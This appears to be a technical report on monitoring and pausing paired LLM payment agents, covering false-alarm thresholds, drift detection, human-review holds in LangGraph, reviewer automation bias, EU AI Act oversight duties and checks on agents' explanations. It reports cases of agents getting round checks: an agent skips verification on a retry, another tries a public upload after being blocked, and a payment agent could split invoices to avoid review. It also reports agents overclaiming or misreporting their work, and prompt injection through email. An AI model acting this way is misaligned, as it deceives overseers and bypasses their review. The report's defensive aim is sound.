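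With α and δ both at 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. The calculation is similar to the one for the 299 checked payments in the previous section. If more than 5% of sound runs exceed some threshold, the chance that none of 59 past runs exceeds it is less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 runs, the chance could be 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit. With 59 runs, the threshold is the highest peak value among them. With 200 runs, it is the fifth-highest peak, so the monitor would have stopped 4 of those runs.

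If there are fewer than 59 runs, the method sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This formally satisfies the guarantee, but someone who looks only at the alarm count could conclude that a month passed without failures. The software should therefore report an infinite threshold as an error.

In practice the company needs more than 59 runs. The two 5% risks can add up to an average false alarm rate of 10%. To keep the average at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would split that 5% into an α of 4.5% and a δ of 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs. They also use half of the past runs to train the classifiers, so the company needs about 232 successful runs in total, or two months of reconciliations.

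Those two months include only 16 failed runs, and the classifiers would learn to recognize failure from about 8 of them. Sadhuka and colleagues found a few hundred past runs sufficient, but they tested this on mathematical problems where 43% of the runs failed. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) avoids the problem by fitting its monitors only to healthy runs and adding up how surprising each new step is. However, the method was designed around four kinds of planted failure, and if both agents misread an invoice, none of their steps may look surprising.

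### How well it works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets, three of math problems and three of question answering. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which estimated the probability of success after each tool call, or a model trained to score reasoning steps. E-valuator stayed within the target false alarm rate on all six datasets.

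On HotpotQA, where the agent has to search for several facts and combine them, the methods compared as follows at a target of 40%:

| Method | False alarm rate | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier: stop if the score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |

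At these rates, e-valuator would stop 60 of the company's 192 sound reconciliations to catch 6 of the 8 failing ones. The raw verifier would stop 115 sound ones to catch 7. E-valuator is better, but 60 needless stops a month may still be too many, and a lower target would catch fewer failures.

The verifier limits what any of these methods can achieve. In these experiments, the verifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, where 0.5 is random guessing. Even a verifier that ranks runs well may not produce useful first alarms at low false alarm rates, according to earlier work cited in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026).

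Sadhuka and colleagues also measured how early the monitor stopped failing runs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, e-valuator stopped them after 5.5 steps on average at a target of 30%, while the other methods that met the target took at least 6.8. In a separate comparison, e-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The raw verifier needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. Losing one correct answer in seven to save a sixth of the tokens is a poor trade for most companies. Early stopping is worth more when it prevents harm, such as a wrong balance that the agents would use in later steps.

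Schirmer and colleagues question whether the likelihood ratio is necessary. They used past runs to set a single threshold on the verifier's score. On MATH, this method was competitive with e-valuator and raised alarms earlier, after about half of the steps. This conflicts with the last row of the HotpotQA table, where a similar method caught fewer than half as many failures as e-valuator. The two studies used different verifiers and mostly different tasks, so the company should try both methods on its own past runs. Once the verifier's scores have been computed, each of Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments takes less than a minute on a laptop.

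A limit on false alarms does not limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues show that the company can instead choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum miss rate, but this raises the false alarm rate. The company would have to base that threshold on failed runs. If it again needed 59 runs, collecting them would take more than seven months at 8 failed runs a month.

### Using it on two agents

All six datasets involve question answering or mathematics, and a single agent did each task, so these experiments did not test e-valuator on a pair of agents that changes financial records. *Divergent Paths* (2026) provides some evidence from tasks with more tool use. Its predictor ended a run early when it predicted success or failure with at least 90% confidence. On Tau2-Bench, this ended 45% of runs early and saved 20% of the steps, but only 84% of the predictions were right. On another benchmark,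 BFCLv3, 90% were right.

For a pair, the verifier should read the joint trace and produce one series of scores. If A and B each have their own monitor with a false alarm rate of 5%, the two monitors together can stop up to 10% of sound runs. Multiplying the agents' ratios is also wrong if both agents rely on the same evidence. Suppose one odd email raises each agent's ratio to 5. The product is 25, which is above the threshold of 20 even though the only evidence is that email. Lin and colleagues explain that a valid ratio for communicating agents must account for their whole shared history, and they list how to construct one as an open problem.

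E-valuator partly avoids this problem when it sets its threshold from past runs, because it counts each complete run as one example. The scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the past runs came from the same pair of agents doing the same kind of work.

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a sequential test for a different decision, when to end a debate among agents. Three models from different companies debated a question, and a fourth model call scored how far they agreed. On school mathematics problems, the debates ended after 1.01 rounds on average and 97% of answers were correct, compared with 99% when every debate ran for five rounds. On multiple-choice exam questions, the agreement score did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 99.5% of debates ran to the eight-round limit.

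The payments company can check for this before deployment by comparing the scores of past sound and failed runs. If the two sets of scores look alike, no threshold will separate them. Morandi also simulated rounds whose scores were correlated. At a target of 5%, the error rates were below 2% with independent rounds but rose to about 7% with strong correlation, because the test counted partly repeated evidence as new.

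### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the past runs that set the threshold. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can change between runs, including the prompts, the model, the tools and user feedback. If the company acquires a business with suppliers abroad, sound runs may contain currency conversions that the verifier scores low, and false alarms will rise. If a new model version explains its work more fluently, the verifier may give wrong matches higher scores, and the monitor will miss more failures without raising any more alarms.

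A change is harder to notice when it comes from an agent adapting to its partner, because no one has installed anything new. Suppose A keeps notes on which explanations B accepted. Over several weeks, A's explanations may come to resemble the accepted ones, whether or not the matches are right. The scores would then no longer mean what they did when the threshold was set.

Even without any change, the guarantee holds only on average across runs. If 10% of sound runs involve foreign currency and have a false alarm rate of 41%, while the other 90% have a rate of 1%, the average is still 5%. The staff who handle foreign suppliers would soon stop trusting the monitor. The company can set a separate threshold for foreign-currency runs, but it needs at least 59 successful runs of that kind to do so.

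### Watching for drift between runs

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in how the system behaves after deployment. The company cannot measure the system's error rate directly, because it learns of many errors only when a supplier complains. But it can count challenges, holds and overrides (held payments that a reviewer releases unchanged) every day. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) warns that the rate at which a system escalates work to people generally differs from its error rate.

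In the earlier payments example, challenges fell because B shared more of A's errors. The table compares that case with a real improvement in A's work. Every challenge leads to a hold, and B catches 80% of the errors it does not share with A.

| | Normal | A makes half as many errors | B shares half of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges and holds per day | 80 | 65 | 64 |
| Overrides, as a share of holds | 60% | 75% | 75% |
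| Wrong payments released per day | 8 | 4 | 24 |

The challenge, hold and override rates are almost the same in these two cases, so the company needs its random checks of released payments to tell them apart. Checking 50 payments a day, at a cost of $200, would find about 1 error over five days in the first case and about 6 in the second.

A model can label more payments than people can. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with many from a model. This raised an alarm considerably sooner when the monitored system began to receive harder questions. The benefit depends on the labelling model's accuracy, so a model that misreads the same invoices that B does would add little.

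Daily checks of these rates also bring back the problem of repeated testing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that a test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every day, will almost certainly give false alarms within a year, 18 on average. The paper proposes a calibration monitor that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs.

For simple counts, the company can use CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations. Challenges normally average 80 a day but vary by about 9 in either direction, so a single day with 64 proves little. To detect a fall to 64, the software updates a total each day:

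new total = max(0, old total + 80 − today's challenges − 8)

The 8 is half of the fall the company wants to detect. The total tends to shrink towards zero on a normal day, but grows by 8 on a day with 64 challenges. With a threshold of 24, the alarm usually comes after three or four days at that level. By a standard approximation, a false alarm would occur about once in 900 days if the daily counts are independent. Month-end peaks would need their own averages.

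The company also has to decide what counts as normal. In simulations, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found that a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning as a fault, while a baseline that follows recent behaviour can miss a slow decline. They suspect that no monitor can avoid this trade-off. A reasonable compromise is to update the baseline only after a person has checked a sample of payments and confirmed that the change in behaviour is harmless.

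### When to recalibrate

There is no agreed schedule for such checks, and Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. But recalibration should always follow a new version of either agent's model or of the verifier, a changed prompt or tool, a new type of task, or a drift alarm that a person has confirmed. Software can detect the first two from the version fields in the log.

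After such a change, the old threshold has no guarantee until the company collects new runs with known outcomes. The company can get these by having the new version repeat past reconciliations in a copy of the system where nothing it does takes effect. If that isn't possible, people should review every run until there are enough successful ones.

The new sample must include runs that the monitor stopped. Runs that finished never exceeded the old threshold, so if the company uses only those runs and the same scoring method, the new threshold cannot be higher and will usually be lower. Each recalibration would then make the monitor stop more sound runs. To prevent this, the company can finish a random selection of the stopped runs in the test copy, record whether they succeed, and give them extra weight to represent the stopped runs it did not finish.

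## Holding work for human review and resuming it

A payment goes on hold when its score falls below the confidence limit, when a fixed rule requires a review, or when neither the agents nor a program can settle a challenge. A person then has to decide, possibly hours later, and the agents and everything around them keep working in the meantime. Most of the faults described in this section arise during that wait.

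*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which agents can rearrange parts of an application while it runs, but separate software limits what they can change. The rules for holding work need the same protection. Otherwise, a malicious email could get agent A to edit the rule that sends changed bank details to a person for review.

### The states of a hold

The coordinating software keeps one state for each payment and logs every change. It refuses any change that is not in this table:

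| From | To | Cause | Who may cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Challenged | An objection with evidence | Either agent, a program check or a person |
| Running | Held | A low score, or a rule that requires review | Coordinator |
| Challenged | Running | A program check refutes the objection | Coordinator |
| Challenged | Amended or rejected | A corrects or withdraws the payment | A |
| Challenged | Held | No program can settle the objection | Coordinator |
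| Held | Released | Approval of this version | Authorised reviewer |
| Held | Amended | A correction | Authorised reviewer, or A at the reviewer's request |
| Held | Rejected | A refusal | Authorised reviewer |
| Held | Expired | The deadline passes without a decision | Coordinator |
| Amended | Running | The new version starts all its checks again | Coordinator |
| Released | Held | The facts changed before the money moved | Payment gateway |
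| Any | Stopped | An emergency or repeated failures | Any reviewer, or the coordinator under a fixed rule |
| Stopped | Held | Someone has found the cause | A named manager |

Neither agent can release a held payment. Stopping is easier than restarting because a needless restart can cost money, while stopping needlessly wastes some time. After a restart, unfinished payments go back to a reviewer.

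A release covers one version of one payment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows how easily an approval can be applied to an action it didn't cover. In auto mode, a language model classifier approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, for instance because the user had approved a similar one earlier. The record of an approval should therefore name the payment, version, amount and account, and the gateway should accept it only when all four match.

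### Holding an action, an agent or both

| What the company holds | What keeps running | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | Both agents, on other invoices. Changes A made while preparing the payment stay in force | The doubt concerns one amount or document |
| One agent | Its partner, any sub-agents it started and payments it has already submitted | One copy may have read a malicious message or lost track of its task |
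| Both agents | Other copies of the pair, scheduled jobs and payments already at the bank | Nobody can tell which agent is at fault, or their shared memory is wrong |

The hold has to cover everything in doubt, but a wider hold wastes capacity. In the fraud example, the company should hold the payment, the changed supplier record and A-17, because the fraudulent email is still in A-17's context and could affect its next task. B-04 can keep working, since it made its comparison correctly, although the record it used was false.

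### How LangGraph pauses and resumes work

LangGraph, a widely used framework from the company LangChain, builds an agent system as a graph of steps, called nodes. According to LangChain's documentation, a developer pauses a step by calling the function `interrupt()`. LangGraph then saves the graph's state through a component called a checkpointer, sends out a message such as the details of the payment, and waits indefinitely. To resume, the program runs the graph again with the reviewer's answer and the same thread identifier, since a new identifier would start an empty thread. For production use, LangChain advises a checkpointer that writes to durable storage such as a database.

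When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it runs the whole step again from the beginning, including any code before the pause. If a step adds a new supplier and then asks for approval, it may add the supplier twice. LangChain recommends putting such changes after the pause or in a separate step. Changes that must come before the pause should be idempotent, meaning that repeating them has no further effect. Setting an account number to a given value is idempotent, but adding $400 to a balance is not.

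The way `interrupt()` pauses a run could also lead to a wrong payment. It raises an exception, the signal Python programs use for errors. If the developer has wrapped the call in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and LangGraph never pauses.

When one step has several questions for the reviewer, LangGraph matches the answers to the questions by their order. If the order changes when the step runs again, an approval meant for one payment could be applied to another. When parallel branches pause at the same time, the program can pair each answer with its question's identifier.

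LangGraph checks the form of an answer only if the developer supplies a typed schema, which requires version 1.2.12 or later. Without a schema, a program that tests only whether the answer counts as true would accept the text "no" as an approval, because Python treats any non-empty text as true.

### What goes wrong when a pair pauses

A hold on a payment must also cover the data that led to it. In the fraud example, version 7 of the supplier record, which contains the fraudulent account, stays in the database after the payment is blocked. Another copy of A could use it for the next invoice, and B would again find that the account matches. The database should therefore serve version 6 until a reviewer approves version 7, and the coordinator can use the "Follows" column of the log to find and hold everything that depends on version 7. The agents may also have copied the held result into their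 notes, so the coordinator should add a message to both contexts that the result is unconfirmed.

An agent may also treat the hold as an error and try another way. In one example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent's deployment command failed a check, and the agent retried with an option that skipped verification. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A payment agent might similarly split an invoice into two payments, each too small to need review.

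The payment tool should therefore return a definite status, with a hold number and an instruction to go on to the next invoice. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier instructs the agent to look for a safer way to do the job when an action is blocked. During a hold, paying the invoice any other way would bypass the reviewer, so the gateway should refuse a second payment for the same invoice whatever the agent does. For approvals in an outside system, LangChain advises submitting the job once, saving its identifier and looking up its status on resumption. If the approval is still pending, the program should pause again instead of submitting a new job.

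If agent A is on hold and does not reply, its partner, B, may ask a new copy of A to do the work. To prevent this, the coordinator should tell both agents about the hold and should be the only component that can start new copies.

Either agent may have started sub-agents, for example to read long contracts, and pausing the parent may leave them running. Anthropic also points out that inside a sub-agent, the parent's instruction takes the place of the user's, so every task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs its classifier when work goes out to a sub-agent and again when the results come back. If the second check finds a problem, it adds a warning but does not discard the results.

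The coordinator should record which agent started each sub-agent, and the gateway should check the state of the whole task before every tool call. Then, while a payment is held for review, a sub-agent that is still running can't move money or change shared records, and its results are held along with the payment. A warning alone would be too weak, because the parent agent could still act on those results.

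Approval may come after the facts have changed. Suppose A prepares a payment at five in the afternoon and a reviewer approves it at nine the next morning. Overnight, the supplier may have sent a credit note, or a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand. LangChain recommends rereading external data after a long pause, before making any change. The approval should list the versions of the invoice, order and supplier record that the reviewer saw, so the gateway can compare them with the current versions just before it pays. If any differ, the gateway returns the payment to the held state. It also has to lock the records while it compares and pays, or one of them could change in between.

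The system may also pay twice when it resumes. LangGraph might rerun a step that has already made the payment, or the program might crash after the bank accepts the payment but before the log records it. Moving the payment after the approval does not prevent a second payment after such a crash, because retrying a failed step can repeat an effect that has already taken place, as LangChain warns.

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the gateway sends with each payment. If the bank receives a second request with the same key, it returns the first result and moves no money. The key has to stay the same when the step runs again, so the program should derive it from the invoice rather than generate it at random. The key also shouldn't include the version number, because then versions 1 and 2 of a payment could both go out. If the bank doesn't support such keys, the gateway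 has to search the bank's records for the payment before trying again.

### What the reviewer needs to see

The screen should first show the exact action: the payee, the account, the amount and the time the money would leave. Next should come the reason for the hold, then the original invoice, order and delivery note, because A's summary of them may contain the error. In the fraud example, the reviewer also needs to see the old and new accounts side by side and the email that preceded the change. The screen should also give the phone number that was on file before the task began, because a number from the email would reach the fraudster.

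If the reviewer has already seen version 1, software should mark every difference in version 2. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents. Some felt they had to reread all the code after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Ordinary software has to make the comparison, since an agent that made an unwanted change may also omit it from its summary.

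Reviewers should see the agents' own explanations and scores last. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its classifier reads, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic left both in, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, who need the documents anyway. But the company could easily have reviewers record a provisional decision before the screen shows B's verdict.

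The reviewer also needs more choices than approve and reject. A reviewer who lacks a document should be able to ask for it or pass the case to a colleague instead of guessing.

### When nobody answers

Because LangGraph waits indefinitely, the company has to set its own deadline and decide what happens when it passes. If p is the probability that a held payment is wrong, releasing it without review makes sense only if

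p × cost of the error < (1 − p) × cost of the delay

With the original figures, 32 of the 80 payments that B challenges each day are wrong, so p is 40%. Releasing a challenged payment without review would cost 0.4 × $400 = $160 on average. This would be justified only if delaying a correct payment cost more than $267, which is unlikely for an ordinary invoice.

Suppose instead that the held action changes a supplier's category in the accounts, and that someone can undo a mistake for $2. With the same p, release costs $0.80 on average, so releasing the action makes sense if the delay would cost more than $1.33. When a hold expires, the default should therefore be to keep the action blocked if the company can't reverse it, and otherwise to let it go ahead if the log marks it for a later check.

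Some actions are reversible only for a while. The company can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow until the bank processes it, so a late reviewer may still be able to stop it. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If an insurance premium is due at midnight, an expired hold could leave the company without cover. Such a payment needs an early review deadline, after which the coordinator passes it to a second reviewer.

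The second reviewer must have at least as much authority as the first. If a $40,000 payment requires a senior manager's approval, the request should not go to whoever happens to be online. Nobody should be able to approve a change they requested. If there is nobody to ask, the cautious choice is to end the work. Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user after 3 blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if it is running without a user.

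### How long held work waits

At 6 minutes each, 80 holds take up all of one reviewer's eight-hour day. Because holds arrive irregularly, the reviewer will sometimes have none to review and can't make up that time when several arrive at once.

In a simple model with one reviewer, holds arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that the arriving work takes up,

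mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × mean review time

| Holds per day | ρ | Mean wait before review | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 64 | 80% | 24 minutes | 4 |
| 72 | 90% | 54 minutes | 9 |
| 76 | 95% | 114 minutes | 19 |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without bound | Grows without bound |

At 80 holds a day, the backlog would average about 45 payments after 20 working days and about 160 after a year. Increasing holds from 64 to 76 a day adds 19% to the work but makes the wait nearly five times as long.

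These are long-run averages in working time, and they assume that the backlog carries over to the next morning. At 76 holds a day, the queue would take weeks to reach its average length. If every review took exactly 6 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Month-end peaks would make the waits longer.

The last column of the table also shows the effect of holding whole agents. Suppose the company runs twenty copies of A and stops a copy whenever one of its payments is on hold. An average of 4 copies would be idle at 64 holds a day, and 19 at 76. In practice, the idle copies would produce fewer holds, so the queue would settle at a lower level, but only because the company was paying fewer suppliers.

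With a second reviewer and one shared queue, the mean wait at 80 holds a day falls to 2 minutes. The 0.99 confidence limit from the earlier example needs far more reviewers because it adds 336 reviews a day to the 64 challenges, making 400 reviews, or 40 hours of work. Five reviewers would have no time to spare. Six reviewers sharing a queue would keep the mean wait under 4 minutes, but with separate queues it would be 30 minutes. Cases should therefore go to the next free reviewer unless they need special knowledge.

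Reid and colleagues list overloaded oversight, where reviews pile up before people can intervene, as one of the failures of multi-agent systems. The overload may not show in the queue, because reviewers under pressure can spend less time on each hold. If the reviewer with 76 holds a day spends 3 minutes on each instead of 6, the mean wait drops from 114 minutes to under 3. The company should therefore track the time per review as well as the length of the queue.

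### Whether reviewers catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving repeated requests. Both would make a hold less useful than it appears in the log, because the log records careless and careful approvals the same way.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so these rates alone do not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more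 prompts.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught only 6. If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. People and models can therefore miss the same cases too, and a person who reviews what an automated check lets through may add less than their own detection rate suggests.

Anthropic sells the product that these results favour, and the testers worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have been their own. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to the mode alone.

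The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain how attention slips. The developers rarely watched agents as they worked. When they reviewed the results, they used shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

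In a small interview study, one developer gave the same prompt to two agents and had more confidence in the result when they agreed. This shortcut is particularly dangerous with a pair of agents, because the reviewer may count B's approval as a second opinion when both have misread the same invoice. Practices varied, and another developer read and approved every line. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study did not measure how many errors shortcuts like this let through.

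If the payment reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch about 4 of the 32 wrong payments on hold and release the other 28. With the 8 that B misses, 36 of the 40 wrong payments would go out, costing $14,400 a day. B's holds would stop very few wrong payments, even though B had caught 80% of them.

The reviewers will probably do better than that, because they have a specific objection to check and 40% of the payments they see are wrong, whereas nearly all of the testers' prompts were harmless. Claude Code users also look more closely at some decisions than others, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The cost tables so far are mostly based on reviewers catching every error, but that isn't a safe assumption. The company can measure how many errors they actually catch by placing known errors in the queue.

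### Approving each action or supervising outcomes

The main argument for approving each action is that some harm cannot be undone. If a fraudster receives a transfer today and the supplier complains in 60 days, a review of outcomes will find the error but not recover the money. An approval also makes a named person responsible for the decision. Despite its experiment, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's request, so it is not a complete substitute for human review.

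One reason to supervise outcomes is that people get rid of approvals when there are too many. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed all permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Another reason is that some harm is visible only across many actions. Twenty small payments to one new account may each look ordinary, but a daily total for each account would make them stand out.

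Approving a plan lies between the two, since one decision covers many actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more closely, though users may also reject plans because they prefer another approach. The weakness is that an agent may depart from a plan after the reviewer approves it, which is the first shortcut in the list above. The gateway can prevent this by enforcing the plan. If a reviewer approves 50 payments to listed accounts, with an amount for each, the gateway refuses a payment to any other account or for any other amount.

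For the payments company, individual approval makes sense for changes of bank details, very large payments and challenges that no program can settle. If five suppliers change their details each day, those reviews take half an hour, and each protects every later payment to that supplier. The company can supervise the remaining payments through random checks and account totals if its measured error rate is low enough to release them without review. If reviewers turned out to miss most errors, more approvals would take time but add little safety, and that time would be better spent getting independent evidence, such as by phoning the supplier.

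### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Like the logging duties, it would probably apply to a pair of agents that sorted job applications but not to a pair that paid suppliers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for both sets of duties.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. They have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

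- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The Article does not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

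The last item on the list takes some design work when there are two agents, because a stop button that halts A but leaves B or a sub-agent running would not bring the system to a safe state. The provider also has to decide what happens to work in progress, for example if the agents in a hiring system have already sent half of the rejection letters.

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch and no maximum workload. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Workload is part of that context. A provider can use its instructions to warn about this bias, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets.

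The European Commission's *Article 26* page says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The Article does not define "support", but a deployer that gives one reviewer 80 six-minute cases a day would struggle to show it had provided enough.

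## Checking whether an agent's explanation is true

A reviewer who opens a held payment usually finds the agent's reason for its decision next to the documents. Suppose A has approved invoice 9102, for $900, and explains, "The invoice matches purchase order 640." The explanation is plausible because matching a purchase order is a sensible reason to approve an invoice. It is accurate if its factual claims agree with the log and the documents, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision.

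The same sentence can have several different histories behind it:

| What A did | Plausible | Accurate | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the order, which is for $600 | Yes | No | No |
| Opened the order, which matches, but would approve anything from this supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relied on the order, but misread its total of $600 as $900 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relied on the order, which matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |

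An explanation can pass all three tests and still support a wrong decision. In the fraud example, B said it approved the payment because the account matched the supplier record. That explanation was plausible, accurate and probably B's actual reason, but the record was false.

A reader can judge whether an explanation is plausible from the text alone, so this check takes almost no effort but provides very little evidence that the explanation is true. Models are also poor at judging plausibility. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models evaluating sources responded to how methodical a source sounded, but hardly at all to whether its statistics were possible. Letting the models reason before answering did not correct this.

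### Comparing claims with tool records

The easiest useful test is to look in the log for each action the agent claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) applied this test to coding agents. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it read files and searched the text of the tests but never ran them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of a project, but its log contained no push command. Other reports gave counts, such as 62 new tests, that nobody could confirm from the log.

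The comparison has to cover what each tool returned, because an agent may describe a failed action as a success. *HINTBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports uploading five files when two of the uploads failed. Agents can also deny events that happened. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) put agents in folders containing a file that a program would load by mistake in place of a standard component. One agent claimed that this file had never run, though the audit log showed 19 executions.

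Claims about outcomes are harder to check than claims about actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The agent had run the test, but the plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A payment agent would make the same mistake if it reported a payment as completed when the bank had only accepted it for processing. A program can catch these mistakes if the company specifies which log entry each outcome requires, such as the bank's final confirmation.

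If A explains itself in free text, a language model has to pick out the claims, and it may misread them. It is simpler to have A fill in a form with the document number, the version, the quoted value and the action it took. A program can compare these fields with the log using very little compute, so the company can check all 1,000 payments a day.

### How often agents overclaim

An agent overclaims when its final report describes work that its own log shows it did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this for 12 models on five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. Every task was feasible, and the files fit within each model's context. A file counted as opened if the agent or one of its sub-agents received even one line that appeared in no other file.

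Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model compared each report with the list of unopened files. In the incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of reports, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of incomplete runs in which the agent didn't disclose the gap, at 59%, and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96%.

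Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. The figures are not directly comparable, because Transluce counted severe cases among all sessions, while Smyth and colleagues counted any undisclosed gap among incomplete reviews. For the payments company, the higher rates matter mainly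 for long jobs. An agent that reports reconciling all 200 supplier accounts has had more opportunities to skip something than one that reports checking a single invoice.

Using more agents does not solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited sub-agents. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83–100% of their reports, depending on the model, did not disclose that. For the Claude models, this share was higher with delegation than without. One possible reason is that the agent writing the report knows much of the work only from its sub-agents' accounts. Anthropic acknowledges in its Opus 5 documentation, which Smyth and colleagues quote, that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them.

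### Checking the cited evidence

The next step is to check that the evidence exists and that the agent had it before making the decision. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) checks each reference's quoted words, their position in the text, the document version and a hash against an unchangeable copy of the source. For invoice 9102, a program would fetch the version of order 640 that A cites and confirm that its total is $900. It would then look for a log entry showing that the tool gateway returned that version to A.

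That entry has to come before the decision in the log's chain of "Follows" links. If A opened the order only afterwards, to write its explanation, the order cannot have been the reason for the approval.

The gateway must also have returned the relevant part of the document. In the overclaiming study, agents read less than half of the lines in 17.8% of the runs in which they opened every file. They reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. If order 640 has three pages and A received only the first, A cannot have compared the invoice with a total on the third.

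An agent that would approve anything from this supplier can still pass, because it may open the order as a routine step and quote it correctly.

### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

To find out whether the approval depended on the order, the company has to change the order and run A again. Software can replay the task from the log in a test copy of the system. The replay should start just before A reads the order. If it started later, A's context would already contain its own note that the order matches.

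In 20 reruns, A receives the original order. In another 20, it receives an order for $600 and everything else stays the same. The unchanged runs are necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If A approved this invoice 80% of the time whatever the order contained, a single rerun with the altered order would have a 20% chance of ending in a rejection, which would look like an effect of the change.

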